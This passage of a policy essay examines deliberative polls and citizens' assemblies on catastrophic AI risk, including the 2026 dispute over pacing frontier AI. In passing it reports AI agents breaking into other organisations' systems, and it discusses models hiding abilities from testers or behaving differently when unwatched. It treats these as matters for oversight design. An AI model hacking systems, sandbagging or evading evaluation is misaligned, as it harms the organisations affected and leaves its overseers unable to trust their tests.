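The speakers probably contributed to this. The main expert, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs and Swiss projects. Two members of parliament discussed digital sovereignty, security and regulation. Nobody on the programme seems to have been asked to explain how an AI system might cause a catastrophe or why some researchers think it unlikely. The format may also have contributed, because each group had to write proposals for Swiss society and Swiss policymakers. It is hard to see what either could do about a model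 under development in California.

Even an open agenda depends on who speaks. One proposal is for lasting funding for AI research, and it lists EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build, among the possible recipients. Participants rated the EPFL team's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have wanted the funding on its merits. An organiser with no stake in the outcome would still have been better.

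### An audience asked about extinction

The event that did cover catastrophe took place at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that warns of extinction from superhuman AI, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections collected from colleagues, such as that systems trained on human writing may understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

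In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience the same questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

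Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because there were so few bands that the median could only move from the middle of one to the middle of the next. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

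| How much people had heard about the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% of experts who lowered their estimate are two people, so that row is weak evidence. The trend across the other rows is clearer and fits the studies in which people who know less change their minds more. But the researchers asked about familiarity only after the talk, and people whose views had just changed may have remembered knowing less than they did.

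These numbers are almost no evidence of what the public thinks. The audience had chosen to attend an evening about a book with that title, and its average estimate was already around 50% before anyone spoke. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answering a similar question gave a median of 5% and an average of 16%, though their question didn't tell them to assume that companies would face little interference. At Harvard, half the people in the room didn't complete both surveys, and some of the 40 who answered only the first may have left unimpressed.

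About an hour separated the two surveys, so the day's news can't explain the change. But without a control group, we can't tell whether the audience responded to the strength of the arguments or simply moved towards the speaker. A fair comparison would have a similar audience listen to a well-informed sceptic for the same hour. If that audience's estimates fell by six points, the Harvard result would be evidence of persuasion and not of better judgement.

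Confidence rose too, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people who had heard only a little before. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. The increase could equally be a concern, because researchers disagree widely about this probability, and an hour with one advocate, even under fair questioning, is a poor reason for a newcomer to become much more confident in an estimate.

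The Harvard audience also moved in the opposite direction from the deliberators, becoming more alarmed about AI. In all four countries at Meta's 2023 forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points. The Norwegian participants became more supportive of AI, and the Swiss reported a more favourable view of it. The deliberators heard mostly about AI's uses, while the Harvard audience heard a talk about extinction, so nobody can predict from either result what a random sample would conclude about catastrophic AI risk after hearing both sides.

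### What the sponsors did

Meta gives one clear example of a forum that changed a product. Its 2022 event on bullying in virtual worlds helped lead it to offer "mute assist", which detects speech automatically, to people who build worlds on its Horizon platform. Its claims about AI are vaguer. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants' answers guided how it notifies users, what its chatbots remember, and its choice of a more neutral default tone.

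The neutral tone does match the results, since the most popular proposal in that part of the agenda was for chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default. Memory is harder to credit to the forum, because a company that sells personalised services would surely have wanted chatbots that remember anyway. Meta cites an "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations as long as users know, and support for that was between 74% and 84%. Support was higher, between 78% and 88%, when users could also see and delete their history, a condition Meta left out of its description of the consensus.

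When the 2024 results came out, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* promised that Meta would disclose more about how it acted on them, and that the Lab would call past participants to tell them what Meta had done. Meta's page on that forum, updated in March 2026, lists findings but names no product that changed, and the same is true of its page on the industry forum. Cohere's chief AI officer said that the participants' views underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities, including security and privacy. That may be so, but a result that confirms what a company was already doing can't show that the public influenced it. These cases give some support to the suspicion that invited participation mostly lends legitimacy.

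In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a law that The Gazette describes as one of the first in the country designed to regulate "algorithmic discrimination". Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked policymakers to address industry's fears, and he worried about Colorado "going it alone". The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. At a special session in August 2025, legislators tried to agree on a compromise with consumer groups and the technology industry. Kiowa County Press reports that the deal collapsed after the industry objected, and the law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, settled for a delay to 30 June 2026.

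Stanford held its poll two months later. By then the people who could delay the law were negotiating with the people it would regulate, and the debate had moved to a working group that the governor set up to find changes both sides could accept. The group issued recommendations in March 2026. Birkeland (2026), in *AI policy group makes recommendations*, quotes Rodriguez, who said that "the devil's in the details" and that consumers must know they can see a decision about them and correct it. The 52 Coloradans had also discussed consumers' rights, but no official had to reply to them because the Stanford lab, not the state, had organised their event.

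The Swiss assembly was in a similar position, because a university had convened it and its proposals went to authorities who hadn't asked for them. The EPFL AI Center calls the proposals a working basis for further reflection. In Snohomish County the government itself asked the question, so the residents' proposals have a better chance, though it is too early to say what the county will adopt.

National governments have mostly asked for written comments on AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) studied consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Japan's 2012 energy consultation, during which campaigners urged people to write, drew over 170 times as many comments as Australia's.

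Few of the comments on AI came from people outside the field. More than half of the Colombian respondents were academics. In Australia, 36% of the published submissions came from individuals, and most of the rest came from firms, research bodies and other organisations. The United States had the highest share from individuals, at 74%, but a third of them were anonymous. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the governments advertised its call widely or gave citizens the information they needed, and that officials didn't respond to what they heard. They base the last point on what governments published about how they used the comments. Officials may have considered more than they acknowledged, but the people who commented had no way of knowing.

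The American consultation came closer to catastrophic risk than any of the deliberations. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether developers should be free to publish the weights of "dual-use foundation models", which would let anyone run the models on their own computers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had defined such models by their possible dangers, including helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control. The government therefore put its most serious question about AI to people who read official notices. Many of the anonymous respondents strongly favoured open systems, and nobody knows whether a random sample would have agreed with them after a weekend of deliberation.

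Public opinion has not changed federal policy on the pace of AI either. After AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, and *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposed that a citizens' assembly decide the pace. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins."

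He could do so with little political risk. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll that month of 1,502 registered voters. It was commissioned for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Half said AI was moving too fast, and voters of both parties thought the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide its future. But AI came last when pollsters asked voters which of 13 issues they cared about.

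## What carries over from nuclear power to catastrophic AI risk

Organisers of a deliberative poll on catastrophic AI risk could copy much of what Japan and South Korea did. Random selection, a booklet checked by both sides and experts who disagree with one another should work as well for AI as for reactors. But the AI organisers would lack three things the nuclear organisers had: an operating record to draw on, a government with authority over every plant and a question that could be answered with a percentage or a yes or no.

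### Where the two cases differ

Japan's participants had a recent disaster in mind. A panel on AI would have no disaster on that scale to remember, so by Sunstein's reasoning it could easily be too complacent. The booklet would therefore have to make an unfamiliar harm concrete without dramatising it.

Japan's organisers were rushed, and a panel that meets before a disaster would have more time. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks major American legislation on AI safety is unlikely before a serious incident. If so, Congress will probably write its rules in a hurry, and the conclusions of a panel that had already met would help. Until then politicians have little reason to convene one, since voters ranked AI last among 13 issues in September's poll.

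Reactors also have an accident record. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and three large plants, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have had accidents that melted the fuel. That is about one accident per 7,000 reactor-years. Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and they are consistent with anything from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000. A new design may be much safer, but an engineer who tells a panel that the chance is one in a million has to explain why it is so far below the historical rate.

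There are no past AI catastrophes to count. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was about three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. A lay panel won't be able to tell which researchers are right after a weekend of reading.

Japan's options all lay on a single scale, though they left out what many participants wanted. Proposals for AI, such as outside testing, legal liability, waiting periods and treaties, differ in kind, and no government has reduced them to a short list. Whoever does so will have more influence over the result than Japan's officials had.

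Japan's government could have closed every reactor in the country, although American, British and French officials pressed it about the consequences. The leading AI developers are private companies in several countries, and a government can regulate only those within its reach. Garekar explains that Trump refuses a slowdown mainly because of the contest with China. American participants would therefore need to say what they want if China accepts similar limits and what they want if it doesn't. A panel in a country without a leading developer could still say which models it wants allowed in its market or what its diplomats should ask for.

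A large reactor takes more than a decade to plan and build, whereas AI companies release stronger models within months. A deliberative poll normally takes six months or more to prepare, and by then the company may have replaced the model that prompted it. So a panel can't sensibly judge individual models, but it can set rules in advance, which is one of the tasks Xiyue would give to a citizens' assembly.

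In the nuclear cases, results tended to last when officials could carry them out quickly or when someone powerful gained from them. A rule that slows AI companies down would meet only the first condition. Companies could start obeying it within days, but they would gain from its repeal, and no group would come to depend on it as landowners and workers came to depend on Texas's wind farms.

The last difference is secrecy. Participants at Keio University doubted the official cost of nuclear power, but the government had published the calculation, so a critic could challenge it on stage. AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI themselves, and some of it, such as exactly how a model could help someone make a weapon, shouldn't be printed in a booklet. A panel doesn't need those details to decide what should happen when testers find that a model can help make a weapon. But its members would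 have to trust the testers' account of what they found, and few people in Japan trusted nuclear experts in 2012.

### The pacing dispute of autumn 2026

American politicians and AI companies spent the autumn of 2026 arguing over whether to slow AI development, a decision that a deliberative panel could help with. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading developer, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call, and two days later Trump rejected it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety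 Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined what legislation might contain, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check each model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a model's training or release if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

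Amodei also wants a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

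Critics soon asked what such a wait would achieve. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of AI development, to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

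Four months is far less than the year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Yet he calls his company's six-week delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Four months may therefore be too short to make the technology safe but long enough for a company to lose its lead.

Others want much more than a wait. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers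 to slow down a little when he ought to stop.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports an objection from Trump's adviser David Sacks, who said companies that want to slow down don't need Washington's permission. Amodei answers that one company's refusal to slow down would be enough to put the public at risk.

Several of these disagreements are about facts that a panel can't establish, such as how soon China would catch up or how long it would take to learn to control a superintelligent system. But the two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, that is, whether a company should go ahead or wait when testers can't tell if a model is safe. Japan's 2012 strategy allowed a reactor to restart only after the regulator had confirmed its safety, while the White House accord largely leaves the decision to AI companies. Which default a society wants is a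 question of values that people can answer without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

National pollsters that autumn mostly asked whether AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and the answers give a minister or senator nothing definite to do. A more useful question would be "After a company has trained a model much more capable than its last one, what should be required before it uses that model to help build the next one?" This question is about one decision at a specific point, and a legislature could write the answer into law.

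### A poll on the waiting period

The dispute already supplies most of a menu for that question.

| Option | Who has proposed something like it | What an opponent would write beside it |
|---|---|---|
| No legal wait; each company decides | The Trump administration | One careless company could endanger everyone |
| 14 days | Anthropic, as a rule for itself | Superintelligence would arrive only about a month later |
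| 60–90 days, with outside testing and a government power to block | Amodei | Research continues with the previous model, and foreign rivals needn't wait |
| No fixed length; the wait ends when outside examiners confirm that the company can understand and monitor the model | Adapted from limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed companies adopt voluntarily | Nobody has agreed on a measure, so the wait might never end |
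| No stronger models while governments negotiate an international agreement | Lifland | China might refuse, and patients would wait longer for new treatments |

The commissioning authority should not draft this list alone. It could appoint equal numbers of people who oppose new legal limits, who want pacing and who want a pause, under a chair whom all three camps accept. Each camp would write its own option and the case for it, and the other two would write replies, much as South Korea's opposing camps wrote their own chapters in 2017. The authority would have to settle the scope before appointing anyone. South Korea's new commission left its time horizon open, and three of its advisers walked out over that.

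About 50 randomly chosen people would then read the draft menu and could add an option. Their job would be similar to that of South Australia's first jury. At Keio, the group that wanted a nuclear share below 10% raised that option on the last morning, when it was too late to change the questionnaire.

Participants would rate every option from 0 to 10 and also pick one. Because the options run from loosest to strictest, the organisers could report the picks cumulatively. Suppose 20% picked no legal wait, 10% 14 days, 35% 60–90 days, 15% the open-ended wait and 20% the pause. Then 70% want at least 60 days and only 35% want anything stricter than 90, so no majority would loosen or tighten the 60–90 day rule. This avoids a problem with averaging, as in South Korea's new deliberation, which could produce a range that nobody chose. The ratings would also show which people have preferences that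 don't follow the order of the scale, such as someone who thinks a pause could work but that a short wait only helps China.

A list of options can also draw people towards the middle one. To measure this, the organisers could leave the pause off the questionnaire for a random half of participants. If the 60–90 day wait got much more support from those who saw the pause listed, part of that support would come from its middle position rather than its merits.

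**Tolerable risk.** The questionnaire would not ask how likely a catastrophe is. One reason comes from Amodei, who thinks it is a mistake to imagine AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on what developers and governments do. If he is right, a probability means little unless we know which rules apply.

Participants could instead name the highest yearly chance of an AI disaster killing thousands of people that the country should accept in return for the benefits. The choices might range from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, plus "none at all". Such a limit can make a disagreement between experts irrelevant. Suppose one expert puts the current chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000. If most participants would accept no more than 1 in 10,000, both estimates are well above the limit, and both experts should give the same advice. Their disagreement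 would matter only if the limit fell between their estimates.

People may pick a small number for the acceptable chance of a disaster without thinking about its size, as Sunstein would expect. Organisers can check for this by asking a random half of the participants about a disaster ten times as deadly. If that half accepts the same chance as the other half, the organisers should put little weight on the figures.

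**Trigger conditions.** A trigger is an observable event that forces a response agreed beforehand. Participants would match events like these with a response, such as telling the regulator, extending the wait or stopping training:

- Outside testers find that a model gives an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon.
- A model can do most of the research needed to build its successor.
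- Testers can't tell whether a model behaves the same way when nobody is watching.

People who disagree about the danger can still agree on an event that would trigger a response. Someone who thinks the event will never happen loses little by accepting the rule, and someone who expects it next year gets protection. The last of the three matters most because it concerns what to do about ignorance.

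Triggers also have weaknesses. Sceptics will worry that overcautious testers will trip them every month, and pessimists that a capable model will hide the ability the testers are looking for. A poorly chosen measurement can also undermine the rule. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies promise not to cross certain limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a milestone. The limits would be based partly on "loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in relying on loss alone. Loss takes no account of the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay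 within a limit based only on loss and still build a much more capable system. The panel should decide which events matter, leave the choice of measurements to specialists, and review both each year.

Choosing speakers is harder for AI than for nuclear power, because the experts disagree about whether there is a catastrophe to prevent. Equal time for each camp lets participants hear every argument, but it can make a rare opinion look common. The organisers could survey several hundred researchers beforehand and print the spread of their answers in the booklet, so that participants know how common each speaker's view is among experts. Speakers should also disclose their financial interests. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and its employees may now own stock whose price depends on the rules under discussion.

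Each camp should name substitutes in advance, so that nobody can stop the event by walking out. Every speaker should also say beforehand what evidence would change their mind. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe building AI safely was impossible, and participants could ask him what would persuade him of that. The answers would be a good source of triggers.

The poll would need a control group, because headlines alone could move opinion in a month as eventful as September 2026. The organisers should draw it by lot from the people who have agreed to attend, since they already differ from those who refuse.

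**Sample size.** The table gives 95% margins of error for simple random samples of three sizes. If two random halves of a sample get different questionnaires, chance alone will rarely produce a gap between their answers larger than twice the full sample's margin.

| Participants | Margin on one percentage | Gap between halves that chance rarely exceeds | Interviews needed if 4.2% attend, as in Japan |
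|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±5.7 points | 11.3 points | about 7,100 |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 8.8 points | about 11,900 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 6.2 points | about 23,800 |

The margins of error are probably about a fifth wider after the discussions, because members of a small group influence one another. A sample of 300 may be enough to estimate a single figure. Comparing two menus takes closer to 1,000 people, and Meta has already held an online forum with 1,545. But a larger sample doesn't correct the bias from people declining to take part. An organiser with a fixed budget might do better to recruit 500 people and spend the rest of the money on paying, reminding and visiting those who are reluctant.

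Trump is unlikely to commission this poll, but a congressional committee could. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have said AI will be a priority. Senate negotiators already have a draft bill that would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Someone will have to define "unsafe", and the triggers a panel chose would be a reasonable starting point.

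A committee can promise only steps it controls, such as holding a public hearing within 30 days of the event, putting every trigger that a majority supported into its bill or publishing its reasons for leaving one out, and asking the same questions a year later. It couldn't promise that the bill would become law. The public affairs scholar Steven Cohen told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes.

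Companies could also promise to accept a panel's answer. If Sacks is right that they don't need permission to slow down, they don't need permission to do this either. A company worried about careless rivals could promise to observe the panel's waiting period for as long as its main competitors did. As with governments, the companies that promise most readily will probably be those that expect an answer they like, so the organisers should get the promises in writing before they publish the menu of options.

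### Faster and larger versions

Even a well-funded organiser would need about six months for all this. There are three main proposals for doing it faster or with more people.

The first is to keep a citizens' assembly in permanent session. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a June 2026 University of Edinburgh report recommending that the British government set up a properly funded standing assembly on AI and society. The recommendation came from a one-day event with 99 stakeholders, not a random sample, from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. In support, the institute cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults did not feel they had meaningful input into government decisions on AI. The survey is evidence of a grievance, but it doesn't show that a standing assembly would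 remove it.

The better argument for a permanent body is that it would already have its members, moderators and working rules when a question arose, and it could revise its triggers every year. Paris and the German-speaking part of Belgium have permanent citizens' bodies, so the idea is workable, though neither has had to keep up with anything that changes as fast as AI. The main drawback is that long-serving members stop being ordinary members of the public, and lobbyists learn who they are. One remedy is to keep a pool of perhaps 2,000 people who have agreed to serve, replace a third of them each year and draw 300 by lot for each question. This would save most of the recruiting time and give lobbyists little notice of whom to approach.

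The second proposal is to let AI run the discussions. Software already manages the speaking queue in Meta's forums. Language models could also summarise arguments, translate and check facts, which would allow tens of thousands of people to take part. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Micah Weinberg, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes how the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long written responses about a disputed piece of land, far more than its staff could have analysed in that depth.

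Micah Weinberg also lists what can go wrong. Summarising tools tend to leave out uncommon views and make people sound more united than they were, and participants usually can't check the result. Officials in a hurry may skip the slow reflection that makes deliberation worthwhile. No recognised standard exists for such tools, and a few private firms control most of them.

Two of these faults would be especially serious in a debate about catastrophe. Neglecting uncommon views may mean missing a warning, because a way the system could fail may at first occur to only one person. And if a model built by an AI company summarises a debate on whether to restrict AI companies, people will distrust the summary even when it is fair.

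Some of the people whose views matter most might also stay away. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a deliberation, such as summarising arguments or spotting disruption. Each person saw six tasks, three done by a human and three by AI. Participants were less willing to join when AI did the work, by 0.30 points on a scale where the average answer was 3.95, and they expected the discussion to be worse.

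An average drop of 0.30 is modest, about 15% of a standard deviation, but the drop was about 0.47 among people whose concern about AI risk was one standard deviation above average and about 0.13 among those one standard deviation below. A poll on AI risk run by AI would therefore tend to underrepresent the people most worried about AI. Suppose half the public is worried, and 8% of them accept the invitation compared with 10% of everyone else. Worried people would then make up 44% of the sample instead of 50%. That error is about as large as the sampling margin for 300 people, and recruiting more participants wouldn't reduce it.

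The respondents were reacting to descriptions, and people may mind AI less once they have tried it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge other experiments in which participants often preferred group statements drafted by AI to those written by human mediators. But people decide whether to attend before they have tried the AI. The German respondents were about as happy with AI as with humans for checking facts, but noticeably less happy with it for summarising arguments, which is the job its advocates most want it to do. An organiser could use software for translation and fact-checking, keep human moderators and say so in the invitation.

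The third proposal goes furthest by sending an AI agent to the meeting in the citizen's place. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An agent interviews a person about an AI safety topic, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another agent drafts the policy. The researchers hope agents could join many more discussions than people have time for, including ones that depend on information a company or government can't release.

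In Anthis and colleagues' main experiment, 746 Americans divided a budget among four safety priorities by joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent, or giving their views to a single AI system that then decided alone. Their average satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 10 was 7.6 when they took part, 6.9 when they sent an agent, and 6.1 with the single system. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap between the single system and taking part in person, but that figure comes from a separate satisfaction questionnaire. On the 1-to-10 scale, agents closed a little over half the gap.

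Even the in-person participants talked to four AI agents, not to other citizens. When the researchers asked them to compare the agents with a discussion among humans, which none of them had experienced in the study, they were evenly split. So the experiment provides little evidence about how agents would compare with a citizens' assembly.

The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people, to see what gave an agent influence. They scored influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one the person wanted, as 100 minus half the sum of the differences. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the score is 80. Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Agents running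 on one company's model had more influence than those running on four others. A forceful speaker also gets more than a fair share in a human group, but a moderator can step in. With agents, anyone who learned what gives them more influence could use it, and 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

A deeper problem is that a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think once they have heard the other side, and a person who sends an agent doesn't hear it. Participants' own budgets moved by 15.4 points on average when they took part and by 13.9 when their agent did. The difference is small, but the study had no group that simply answered twice, so nobody knows how much of either figure is noise. Secret information makes the problem worse, because an owner who hasn't read a classified report can't tell whether an agent that has read it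 still speaks for them.

AI agents might be more useful after a deliberation than in place of one. Members of a standing pool who had spent a weekend deliberating on the trigger conditions could each brief an agent on their conclusions. If a trigger tripped, the agents could give the regulator a provisional answer by the next day, and the members would have a week to confirm or overrule it. All the agents would have to run on the same model with the same message length limit, and no member should be able to change those settings.
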